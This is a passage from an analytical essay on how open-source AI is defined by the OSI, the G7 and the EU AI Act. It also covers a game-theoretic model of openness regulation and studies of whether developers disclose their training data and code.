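The OSI rejects the idea that open source comes in degrees. In 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then its executive director, described open source as a gate that the operating systems Linux and BSD both pass through, despite their very different licences. A participant in the OSI's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* argued that accepting degrees of openness helps openwashers, companies that call a release open while withholding what the term implies. The participant cited Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s, which let people read some of Microsoft's code, often without the right to change or share it.

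Meta has the most obvious interest in a looser definition. When the OSI published its definition, a Meta spokesperson said that "there is no single open source AI definition" and argued that earlier definitions do not capture the complexity of fast-changing models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024).

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) agrees that models differ from software, which is why it wrote a second definition for AI. But the complexity of models does not explain the use restrictions and commercial conditions in Llama's licence, which would fail the 1998 definition too, whether or not training data must be released. The OSI points out in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that it was already objecting to Meta's use of the term before the AI definition existed.

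The G7 ministers, who do not sell models, said that openness "is not binary". They encourage people to say how open a model is instead of just calling it "open". Open Future made a similar suggestion in 2024, when it thought a tiered standard would be the easiest way to settle the dispute over data. Alternatively, it thought the OSI could have kept "open source" for models with open data and chosen another term for the rest.

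The two approaches are closer in practice than they sound. The G7's scheme is graded, but it also contains a threshold, because only its top two tiers have "open source" in their names. Company lawyers and archives have to accept or reject a model, so they need a clear threshold. A researcher choosing between two models below the threshold will learn more from the tiers.

A single scale has its own weakness, because it must rank permissive licences against fuller disclosure. BLOOM's developers revealed far more about its training than OpenAI did about gpt-oss, but BLOOM's licence forbids harmful uses, while gpt-oss has the Apache 2.0 licence. BLOOM therefore belongs in the G7's lowest tier and gpt-oss in the one above. That ranking suits someone building a product but would mislead someone who wanted to know where a model's mistakes came from.

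### Four releases compared

The table applies each standard's published terms to four families of models. Olmo 3 comes with its weights, code, checkpoints and training data. DeepSeek's recent models and gpt-oss have standard open-source licences, but their developers have not published the training data or the complete training code. Llama 4 is released under Meta's own licence. Except for the OSI's trial review of an earlier Olmo model, the results are not official rulings.

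| Standard | Olmo 3 | DeepSeek R1 and later MIT-licensed models | gpt-oss | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSI's AI definition | Yes: weights, code and data are public | No: incomplete training code and data information | No: incomplete training code and data information | No: use restrictions, and too little data information |
| Free Software Foundation's position | Probably not: much of the web text has no free licence | No: training data withheld | No: training data withheld | No: use restrictions and withheld data |
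| Debian's withdrawn Proposal A | Not barred: original data and program are available | Barred from main: no original data | Barred from main: no original data | Already ineligible: licence restricts use |
| Model Openness Framework | Class I: training data included | Class III at most: training code and data missing | Class III at most: training code and data missing | No class: licence is not open |
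| G7 tiers | One of the two open-source tiers, depending on whether web text counts as open data | Open Weights: MIT licence | Open Weights: Apache 2.0 licence | Weights Available: Meta's own licence |
| Digital Public Goods standard | Needs a review: do-no-harm evidence | Needs a review: openness and do-no-harm evidence | Needs a review: openness and do-no-harm evidence | No: licence is not open |

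Llama's licence disqualifies it from counting as open, regardless of its training data. The dispute over data matters more for Olmo, whose developers published their training data but could not give every web page in it a free licence. Even Debian's proposal would not guarantee Olmo a place in the main archive, because the project's ordinary guidelines could still exclude web text that Debian has no permission to redistribute.

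Dropping the requirement to release raw training data would make little difference to whether DeepSeek and gpt-oss count as open. The OSI has already dropped it, and both still fail its definition because their developers have not published the full training code or a sufficiently detailed description of the data. DeepSeek has moved somewhat closer, since the OSI credits it with releasing more of its training code and infrastructure over time.

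Most prominent models are in the same position or further from meeting the definition. RedMonk (2026) examined 68 and set aside 28 that were closed. Of the other 40, half had weights under an OSI-approved licence and half under other terms. None qualified as Open Source AI, whether or not open data was required. Some were borderline, such as those from IBM, which documents its training in detail but does not publish the code. RedMonk asked whether a definition matters if no major competitive model can satisfy it. Olmo shows that a developer can satisfy it, but the OSI accepted descriptions of data partly to keep open-source AI from becoming a niche, and it is still a niche among the leading models.

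## What happens when a law rewards the open-source label?

A company whose model doesn't meet the OSI's definition loses little beyond the open-source label, unless that label brings a benefit. The European Union has attached one through its AI Act, in force since August 2024. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document them for regulators and customers. Developers who publish a model under a "free and open-source licence" can skip part of that work.

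The European Parliament added the exemption before there was an agreed definition of open-source AI. According to the *OSI town hall presentation*, an adviser to a member of the Parliament told policy staff at the Open Source Initiative (OSI) about the exemption and added that "now everybody is wondering: what is Open Source AI?"

The European Commission gave its answer in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the Act according to its own reading, and it has had strong powers to do so since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3 per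 cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The duties an open-source developer escapes

The exemption covers three duties in Articles 53 and 54 of the Act:

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators, including the testing process and results | Yes | No | Yes |
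| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their products | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

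The European Commission draws on the Act's preamble to explain why open models are exempt from some duties. Open models help research and economic growth, it says, and a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model is already fairly transparent. Developers must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary, because weights reveal little about the training data or whether the developer respected authors who had reserved their rights.

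Similar reasoning explains why models with systemic risk get no relief for being open source. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced models and could affect the whole EU market. Developers of these models have extra duties to test them and reduce the danger, and publishing the weights does neither. Developers also cannot recall published weights, which is more reason to require the tests before release.

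The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's summary of the rules, a developer can argue that a model above this threshold lacks the expected capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

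There is also a lower threshold, under which the Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The open-source exemption therefore matters mainly for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations, because developers usually owe none of these duties below that range and the exemption does not apply above it.

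Models inside the range may still be harmful. Developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so the models below a fixed threshold get stronger each year unless the Commission adjusts it, as the Act requires when technology changes. The exemption frees their developers from having to record how they tested the models and what they found, so if a developer never tested for dangerous abilities, no required record would show it.

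People who adapt such a model rarely take on the missing duties. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and removing a model's refusals takes far less.

### Less disclosure than the OSI wants, more room for caution

The Commission did not adopt the OSI's AI definition. The two differ over what a developer must publish and over how far the developer may control access and use:

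| Feature of the release | OSI's AI definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Required | Not required |
| Training data | Detailed description required | Only the public summary that every provider owes |
| Information on capabilities and limitations | Not required | Required |
| Non-commercial terms or limits on user numbers | Disqualify the model | Disqualify the model |
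| Identity checks before download | Conflict with use without permission | Allowed as a reasonable safety measure |
| Bans on dangerous uses | Disqualify the model | Allowed if proportionate |

Models such as gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 fail the OSI's definition, but their licences would satisfy the Commission. They could qualify for the exemption if they stayed below the systemic-risk level and came with the required information.

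In April 2025, the Open Source Initiative's allies in the European Parliament had asked for something stricter. In a letter on the Initiative's website, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), 31 members complained that large companies were calling models open source while restricting their use and withholding code and information about training data. They gave Meta's licence for Llama as their example and asked the Commission to rule out such models.

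The Commission granted about half of this. Its examples of disqualifying restrictions include requiring extra terms once a product passes a certain number of monthly users, which closely matches Llama's licence. But it did not require companies to release training code or describe the data in detail, so a company that drops its commercial restrictions can still keep both private.

The guidelines also allow more gated access. Under paragraph 79, anyone interested must be able to obtain the model freely, but the developer may take "reasonable safety and security measures", such as verifying users, if these do not discriminate unfairly. The European Commission gives country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination. A developer worried about a foreign army using the model would therefore need to screen applicants by something other than nationality.

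Paragraph 87 makes identity checks riskier for the developer. If people must hand over personal data to get the model, the Commission treats this like charging a price, which would end the exemption. The developer keeps the exemption only if it uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. For example, a company could check names against a list of known fraudsters, but it would lose the exemption if it also used the data to send advertisements.

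The guidelines' provisions on use restrictions are hard to reconcile with each other. Under paragraph 80, the licence should allow use "without any restrictions besides" those that preserve attribution or require people to share the model on comparable terms. But paragraph 84 allows "specific, safety-oriented terms that reasonably restrict usage" where a use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Such terms must be proportionate, objective and non-discriminatory.

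Paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception to paragraph 80. A ban on helping to build biological weapons would then easily be allowed. BLOOM's ban on spreading false information would be harder to defend, because much false information doesn't endanger anyone. However, the members of Parliament remembered voting for an exemption that allowed no restrictions on "user or use case", and the Act's wording is that users can "freely" use a model. A court could decide that the Commission had been too generous, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to avoid the question by choosing MIT or Apache 2.0.

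The Commission allows use restrictions and identity checks, but a developer who adds them receives the same exemption as one who doesn't and takes on some legal uncertainty. Since most leading developers had already dropped or were dropping use restrictions, paragraph 84 probably preserves an option that few of them want. It still matters as a precedent because it shows that a legal definition of open source can allow precautions that the OSI's definition excludes.

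### How a threshold affects a developer's choice

Whether an exemption changes what developers release depends on how much it saves them and what they give up to get it. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who may fine-tune it for a particular job.

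They describe openness by a number, ω, from 0 for no release to 1 for a model with every part public and no use restrictions. A regulator announces a threshold, θ, and a penalty, p, that a developer pays if the model is less open than the threshold. Under the AI Act, the penalty would correspond to the cost of the paperwork that an exempt developer avoids, and not to a fine for breaking the law. The game then has three steps:

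1. The two players bargain over δ, which sets the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model.
2. The developer, whose model has a base performance of α₀, chooses how open to make it.
3. The specialist decides how far to improve it, giving a final performance of α₁. In the simplest version, this number is also the total revenue.

The developer's payoff is

(εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω), minus p if ω is below θ.

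The first term is income. As the model becomes more open, the developer loses its share of revenue, δ, and gains a reputational benefit, ε. The second term is the cost of preparing an open release, including documentation and safety management. The third is the cost of running the model for customers, at a rate of c, which falls as users begin to run it themselves.

The specialist's payoff is

(1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

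The specialist keeps more revenue when the model is more open, but pays more of the running costs. Improvements get steadily more expensive as they get larger, and cheaper as the model becomes more open. The specialist does best by choosing

α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω)/2.

A worked example makes the trade-off clearer. Its numbers are only an illustration and do not estimate any company's finances. Suppose the revenue share stays at 0.6, the reputational benefit is 0.4, the running cost is 0.1 and the base performance is 0.5:

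| Openness | Final performance | Developer's payoff before any penalty | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.164 | 0.263 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.048 | 0.378 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | −0.056 | 0.528 |

Without regulation, this developer keeps the model almost closed. If the regulator sets the threshold at 0.2, opening the model that far lowers the developer's payoff by 0.086, so it will comply once the penalty exceeds that. At a threshold of 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 0.202.

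A threshold of 0.8 doesn't work because complying would lose money, so the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. If the penalty rises above 0.25, a closed model loses money too, and the developer withdraws it from the market. With these numbers, no penalty can get the developer to meet a threshold above about 0.64.

For a threshold of 0.2, Qiu and colleagues' formula gives a switching point of 0.11, somewhat higher than in the example. The formula holds final performance fixed, while the example lets the specialist do less when the model is closed. The example is also simpler than the full game, in which the players bargain over the revenue share with the regulation in mind.

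Qiu and colleagues find that the effect of regulation depends heavily on how good the base model is. When the base model is weak, a penalty can leave both the developer and the specialist better off, because the developer opens the model, the specialist improves it substantially, and the new bargain gives the developer a larger share of the proceeds. When the base model is strong, a developer who complies gives up income, so regulation mostly moves money from the developer to the specialist. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the developer keeps the model closed and both lose.

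Without regulation, developers most want to keep their strong models closed. Qiu and colleagues point to Google, which has released weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

The model suggests that the AI Act will have a modest effect. The Commission has set a fairly low threshold, and developers who meet it are spared some paperwork. A company that already publishes weights under the MIT licence to win customers gets the exemption without changing anything. A company earning a lot from a closed model is unlikely to give that up to avoid writing documentation. If the EU had required everything in the OSI's definition for the same reward, fewer companies would have found it worthwhile to qualify. The duties for models with systemic risk apply whether the model is open or closed, so the Act gives developers no reason to open one.

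The prediction depends on the model's assumptions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that companies may aim for a threshold because competitors do, even when the penalty is trivial. They also measure openness on a single scale, so the model cannot distinguish a developer who publishes everything but bans weapons work from one who publishes only weights and bans nothing.

More importantly, the payoffs leave out harm to anyone other than the two players. A better fine-tuned model counts as a gain whether it finds tumours or writes fraudulent emails, so a regulation that benefits both players could leave the public worse off. Qiu and colleagues say a regulator would have to consider safety risks separately.

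### Where the exemption invites openwashing

Companies can benefit most clearly from the gap between the two definitions. A company that publishes weights and a user guide can call its model open source under EU law, even if it withholds the training code and nearly all information about the data. Customers who know the term from software may expect the company to have released much more.

The same company may also skip the documentation it would otherwise have to give those customers. The members of Parliament warned that small businesses would find it "extremely challenging" to assess bias, data protection and copyright risks in a model without information about how the developer built it. The training summary helps a little, but a business that needs test results has to run its own tests or hope the developer published some voluntarily.

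Under paragraph 84, a company could also present a commercial restriction as a safety measure. According to the letter hosted by the Open Source Initiative, Meta prohibited people from using Llama to train other AI systems. A company might defend such a term by arguing that copies could lose the original model's safeguards. The Commission's requirement that restrictions be proportionate and objective should defeat weak versions of this argument, but only if somebody examines the licence.

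Developers initially judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026), a co-founder of the Mozilla project, proposes that a body such as the Commission's AI Office ensure that anyone who claims the exemption meets published criteria. The guidelines, published a year earlier, already supply many of these criteria, so the proposal mostly requires adding a routine check.

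The more duties the open-source label removes, the more tempting it is to misuse. One example is the argument over the EU's voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. The Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules* says that open-source projects could not have complied with the first draft. A later draft no longer required acceptable-use policies, which list forbidden uses of a model.

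In the forum thread *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, one participant asked whether the relaxed rule applied to every model or only to open-source ones, warning that limiting it to open source would have "greatly increased the attraction of open-washing". Someone involved in the OSI's policy work replied that it applied to all general-purpose models. The respondent said the OSI would have accepted an exemption for open source alone, but saw no sense in copying legal prohibitions into everyone's licences. By relaxing the rule for everyone, the drafters removed one reason to claim the label falsely, but they also stopped asking closed developers for a policy that a hosting company can enforce.

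A false label adds to the danger only if the exemption persuades a company to publish weights it would have kept closed or to skip tests it would have run. The reward is small, so it is unlikely to persuade a company to publish its weights. Skipping tests is easier to imagine, especially for a small developer with little money for them, but the Act's ordinary documentation duty mainly requires developers to report their tests and does not set a demanding standard for them.

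### Other rules that use the term

The European Commission uses more than one meaning of open source. Its *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) adopts the OSI's original definition for software and refers to the OSI's list of approved licences. That definition rules out the safety restrictions that the Commission's AI guidelines allow. The strategy promises support for open-source AI models with "appropriate safeguards" but does not define those safeguards. One of its examples of a successful open-source business is the French company Mistral AI, whose models it describes as open-weight.

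Baker proposes making the OSI's AI definition the minimum for any project that seeks EU funding. Projects could earn more money and computing time by reaching a higher class of the Model Openness Framework or meeting the Digital Public Goods Alliance's standard. A grant can be worth far more to a developer than an exemption from paperwork, so developers could plausibly accept a stricter standard to get one. Funders can also set their conditions before a project begins, when its developers can still choose data they can describe.

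This proposal would prevent a publicly funded laboratory from banning weapons work in its licence or verifying who downloads its model, even though the Commission would let a company take both precautions and keep its exemption. The extra money for meeting the Digital Public Goods standard would reward some attention to harm, but the minimum requirements would still rule out both precautions. If the EU adopts Baker's idea, it could avoid this problem by taking the disclosure requirements from the OSI and the rules on access and use from the Commission.

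Definitions vary even more outside Europe. Qiu and colleagues note that under Singapore's proposed framework for generative AI, an open-source model should come with all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain it from scratch, which is more than the OSI requires. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 raised the possibility of exempting "open source foundation models" from rules on disclosing data, but did not define the term. It is odd to reward openness by requiring less disclosure, and without a definition the exemption would have been most useful to companies that did not want to disclose their data.

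Lawmakers can also avoid the label by describing the rights that matter. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) discusses a 2025 California law that requires operating system makers to ask users their age and pass an age range to apps. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux objected that they often had no central accounts through which to do this. Legislators responded with a bill that exempts anyone who distributes an operating system or application under terms that let recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

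These laws cover software, not AI models, but the drafting technique would work for both. Under them, a company gains nothing by calling its product open source if its licence forbids redistribution. The wording leaves out the freedom to use the software for any purpose, so a licence that bans harmful uses might still qualify.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, instead bases duties on what the supplier does. Slater explains that the Act largely excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and gives lighter duties to certain organisations that look after such software. In general, Slater thinks a developer's duties should depend on what it knows and controls, and that openness alone should not exempt anyone.

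For AI models, this principle would rule out a duty to monitor everyone who runs a copy of the weights, which would amount to a ban on publishing them. It would still support a duty on developers to test a model before publication, while they have complete control of it, whatever licence they plan to use.

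## Do developers follow the definitions?

The open-source label brings only small legal benefits, so the OSI's AI definition has to influence developers mainly through reputation and habit. Two years after its publication, hardly any prominent model meets it. RedMonk reviewed 40 models with public weights in 2026 and found none that did. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it looked at came with the information on training data that the OSI asks for. A footnote in Mozilla's report lists the ten criteria for software licences as the OSI's definition, so its count is better evidence about data than about overall compliance with the AI definition.

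Developers are much more willing to use an approved licence than to meet the full AI definition. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data use one, but that this does not mean they meet the definition. Many companies therefore follow the OSI's older list of software licences, which requires little of them, and ignore the newer requirements on code and data.

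### Who publishes code and data

Most developers who go further than releasing weights are not the ones with the most popular models. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined 41 language models, or groups of related models, from 17 families. It classed 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source or reproducible, meaning that the developer also gave substantial access to training code and data, or to information that would let outsiders reproduce the model. Most of the 14 came from universities, non-profits, volunteer groups or public projects. The chipmaker Cerebras was an exception.

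This classification is looser than the OSI's definition, since it includes BLOOM, which has use restrictions. It is also weak evidence that the definition influenced developers. Eight of the 14 models came out before the definition, and three of the other six are later versions of Olmo and K2, two families that were already open. The only newcomers are Apertus, a Swiss public model, and two models from Marin, a project that develops its models in public from the start.

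Olmo, the example people cite most often, is poor evidence that developers follow the definition. It meets the definition partly because the OSI wrote one that models like Olmo could meet. The Allen Institute released the first version of Olmo in February 2024, and the OSI used Olmo to test drafts of the definition that summer.

Other rankings put similar projects at the top. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, gave Olmo the highest score on its openness index, 89 points, and gave no model full marks. The European Open Source AI Index, an academic project with Dutch research funding, covered about 120 families of text models in August 2026 and appears to list them from most to least open. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ and Olmo. Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most widely used families, is near the bottom.

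None of these rankings measures compliance with the OSI's definition. BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, comes third on the European list, although its licence would disqualify it under that definition. IBM's Granite models are in the lower half of the list, yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, ranked IBM first. IBM's 95 out of 100 was the highest score in the index's three editions. Companies score points on that index for explaining what they did, including how they monitor use of a model after release, while the European list gives more weight to whether outsiders can get the materials. Despite IBM's high score, its models fall short of the OSI's definition, as RedMonk found.

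### Disclosure before and after October 2024

If the definition had a strong effect, developers should have started to disclose more after the OSI published it. The best long-run figures point the other way. The researchers behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* had annotators check 2,875 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, which together accounted for about half of all downloads. The table shows how downloads divided between models with and without disclosed training data:

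| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The share with available data fell most between 2022 and 2023, before the OSI had begun drafting its definition, so the definition did not start the decline. It did not visibly stop the decline either, since the share fell by another 5 percentage points in 2024 and almost 14 in 2025.

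These figures measure what people downloaded, which can change even if every developer behaves as before. Until 2022, people mostly downloaded small models that classify text or convert it into numbers for searching, such as Google's BERT. They then turned to image generators and chatbots, whose developers disclose less, so some of the decline reflects a change in demand.

Wan and colleagues also found a decline when they scored 13 companies on transparency. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, and Meta's score halved, but the year-on-year comparison is unreliable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers changed the indicators, made points harder to earn, and scored four companies for the first time. Among companies that publish their best models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba,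 which have far more influence on what other developers use, averaged 30.

Islam and Zaman avoid this problem by applying the same 24 criteria to every model, all concerning pretraining, the main stage of training. Across 24 comparisons between successive releases in a family, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Many of those comparisons predate the OSI's definition. The next table keeps only the eight families with releases on both sides of it:

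| Family | Last release before the definition | Score out of 24 | Latest release after it | Score out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V2 | 6 | V4-Flash | 3 |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | Mamba 7B | 7 | H1 | 6 |
| Gemma (Google) | Gemma 2 | 5 | Gemma 3 | 4 |
| K2 (LLM360) | K2 | 17 | K2 V2 | 15 |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | Ministral 3 | 3 |
| Olmo (Allen Institute) | Olmo 1 | 15 | Olmo 3 | 17 |
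| Phi (Microsoft) | Phi-3 | 9 | Phi-4 mini and multimodal | 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Qwen2.5 | 3 | Qwen3 | 5 |

Five families disclosed less and three disclosed more. Olmo had already improved by Olmo 2, released in November 2024, too soon after the definition to have been much affected by it. More importantly, no family moved from the open-weight group to the reproducible one. None of the 27 open-weight entries met the criteria for access to training code or for replicating the data, although this is partly because of how Islam and Zaman sorted them.

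The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It used the documents available in 2026, not those available on each release date, so older models had more time to accumulate documentation. A developer also lost a point if it kept using an old procedure but did not say so. Points are all or nothing, so a partial release, such as the training code DeepSeek has published, may not earn one.

Total scores can also hide changes in what developers disclose. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained three points, including one for describing the subjects its data covers, and lost three, including one for the computing power used in the final training run. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 because Meta explained its data processing better, but Meta did not repeat the breakdown of named data sources it published for the first Llama. That breakdown matters more for the OSI's purposes than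 the hardware description that also earned Llama 3.1 a point.

Licences changed little. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University researcher who later became the OSI's open-source AI fellow, collected 20,069 models from Hugging Face with the word "open" in their name or description. His *open source ai discovery* reports that 28 per cent had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence and 58 per cent had no known licence. In his monthly counts for the five largest licence groups, Apache and MIT together made up 78 per cent of new models in the year to October 2024 and 76 per cent in the year after. These figures give no sign that the definition changed licensing among developers who use the word "open". They do not show what the leading developers did, because most of the models are adaptations of other people's work.

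### Why developers publish weights and keep data

Developers decide separately whether to publish weights and training data, and they have different reasons for each decision. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, ranging from volunteer groups to large technology companies. Their summary of motives includes widening access to AI, promoting open science, building up a region's AI industry and serving neglected languages, but not meeting a definition of open-source AI. However, people may not mention a norm they take for granted, and several of these motives overlap with the OSI's stated reasons for its definition.

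Large companies talk more about business. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who said of Llama that "the more people who are using it, the more the flywheel will spin". He meant that a large community of users would help Meta improve the model. To get that community, Meta needs to publish the weights but not the data.

Competition explains the timing of many releases better than the definition does. According to Hugging Face (2026), the Chinese company Baidu released no models on its site in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, after the success of DeepSeek's R1. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, also turned to open releases. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and led by more than 400 million downloads by March 2026. In August 2026, Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that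 processed the most text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. RedMonk and Mozilla found no leading model that met the OSI's definition, so these companies evidently did not need to meet it to win users.

Many users do not ask developers to follow the definitions. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own computers. They used software to sort about 52,500 posts by topic, then closely read 134 posts and 2,270 comments. One group, whom the researchers call purists, wanted "open source" to keep a strict meaning. Some purists thought it required releasing the data and training code, so that other people could rebuild the model. Others compared weights to the icons in an open-source program, which users can replace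 but which need not be open.

The pragmatists welcomed any release they could use. Members in general valued privacy, reliability and control, including the ability to get around a model's refusals, and downloadable weights provide all of these. The posts end in January 2025, three months after the definition came out, so the study cannot show whether opinions later changed. The members are also enthusiasts, and business customers may care more about documentation. Wan and colleagues found that the three highest-scoring companies in their index all sell mainly to businesses. This suggests that customers can get a company to disclose more, even if the disclosure does not satisfy the OSI.

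Copyright gives developers a strong reason to keep their data private. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one lawsuit over training data. Authors could use the data description that the OSI requires to find out whether a developer had copied their work. By publishing one, a company would take on that legal risk for a label that few of its users demand. Developers rarely give fear of lawsuits as their reason, so its importance has to be inferred from their incentives. They also have a competitive reason for secrecy, because a detailed description of the data would help rivals.

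Governments have given developers another reason to release weights. Smith and colleagues point out that the United States made openness a priority in its 2025 AI plan, and OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes openness as a "strategic capability" and no longer a technical choice. National policy can also lead to much fuller releases. The consortium behind Apertus trained its model on Swiss public supercomputers and published the weights, data and training code. A public project has no product to protect, and taxpayers can reasonably expect to see the work they paid for.

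These pressures would all exist without the OSI. They account for why companies publish weights and why most of them stop there, so the definition explains little of what the leading developers do. It could matter more to universities and non-profits that already want to be open and need to know what to publish. But according to Linåker and colleagues, Marin borrowed its methods, including public review of proposed changes, from open-source software, and that tradition is much older than the AI definition.

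### From "open source" to "open weights"

The definition may have had more influence on what companies call their models. Meta presented Llama 3.1 as open source in July 2024 but described Llama 4 as "open-weight" when it announced the models the following April. OpenAI used the same term for gpt-oss in August 2025, although "OSS" usually stands for open-source software. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a similar history, in which people first called Llama open source and then argued about whether it was.

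Some developers were already using terms other than "open source" before the OSI published its definition in October 2024. Mistral announced Mixtral in December 2023 as a model with "open weights", and Google introduced Gemma two months later as a family of "open models". The OSI had been criticising Meta's use of "open source" since 2023, so its campaign could have encouraged more careful wording before the definition was finished. Companies also had other reasons to be careful, including the EU's plans to give open-source models special treatment.

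The change is also incomplete. In August 2026 the OSI complained that people often use "open weights" and "open source AI" interchangeably. Mozilla, one of the definition's first supporters, calls its report *The State of Open Source AI* but uses "open" in it to mean downloadable weights unless stated otherwise. No study seems to have counted how often companies used each term before and after the definition, so the main evidence of a change is a few prominent announcements.

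Meta described Llama 4 more accurately than Llama 3.1, but its practices did not become more open. It kept its restrictive licence, and its transparency score fell by half between the 2024 and 2025 indexes. If the OSI's criticism led Meta to choose a more accurate term, the definition helped customers understand what they were getting. But it did not give them access to any more of the model or change how risky it was to publish the weights.

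A definition could even discourage disclosure. A company that can't meet the OSI's standard can call its model open-weight instead, which doesn't commit it to releasing data or code. It may then see less reason to publish anything beyond the weights. There is no direct evidence that any company has reasoned this way, but the fall in disclosure fits this explanation as well as it fits the definition having no effect.

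### Looking for a changed release

The evidence would be clearer if a developer had changed its licence or published its data and given the definition as the reason, but none of these studies identifies one that did. The closest case is NVIDIA's adoption of the OpenMDW licence. However, NVIDIA chose the licence before the Linux Foundation had applied for the OSI's approval, and that application concerns the OSI's definition of open-source software, not its definition of open-source AI.

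NVIDIA also publishes some of its training data. Artificial Analysis gave one of its Nemotron models 67 points for openness, citing the company's detailed reports, tools and datasets. Publishing data is more substantial than adopting a new label, and large companies rarely do it. But NVIDIA has an obvious commercial motive, because it sells the chips that others need to train models on that data.

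BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon failed the OSI's trial reviews, but the OSI thought they would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms, which is much easier than publishing new data. Falcon's developer released a newer model, Falcon-H1, in 2025 under its own licence, which still came with an acceptable-use policy. If the OSI's label were very attractive, a developer this close to earning it would have been among the first to change its terms, though one developer's choice proves little.

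### What a better study would compare

This evidence does not rule out that the definition had an effect, because nobody knows whether disclosure would have fallen further without it. For example, if disclosure fell by two points among developers who wanted the OSI's label and by five among similar developers who did not, the definition might have slowed the decline.

A better study would score each model on the documents available when it was released, using archived web pages. It would cover at least two years on each side of October 2024 and allow for how long models take to train, since developers had planned many early 2025 releases before the definition existed. It would also account for the EU's AI Act, which has required most developers of general-purpose models to publish a training summary since August 2025. Otherwise, the researchers might credit the OSI with disclosures that the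 law required.

Researchers could then compare different kinds of disclosure by the same developer. The OSI requires information about data processing but not about the computing power used in training. If the definition influenced developers, disclosure about data processing should have fared better after October 2024 than disclosure about computing. Islam and Zaman recorded 13 losses and nine gains in disclosure about processing, and ten losses and six gains for computing, a net loss of four for each. These totals combine releases from before and after the definition, and the two categories contain different numbers of criteria, but separating the same records by date would be an easy first test.

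Researchers should also interview developers soon after they decide what to release, including those who decided against publishing their data. Linåker and colleagues spoke to people who had chosen some form of openness. A developer who had prepared a dataset for publication before the company's lawyers blocked it could say whether anyone had mentioned the OSI in the discussion.

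## Does the demand for unrestricted access rule out more cautious releases?

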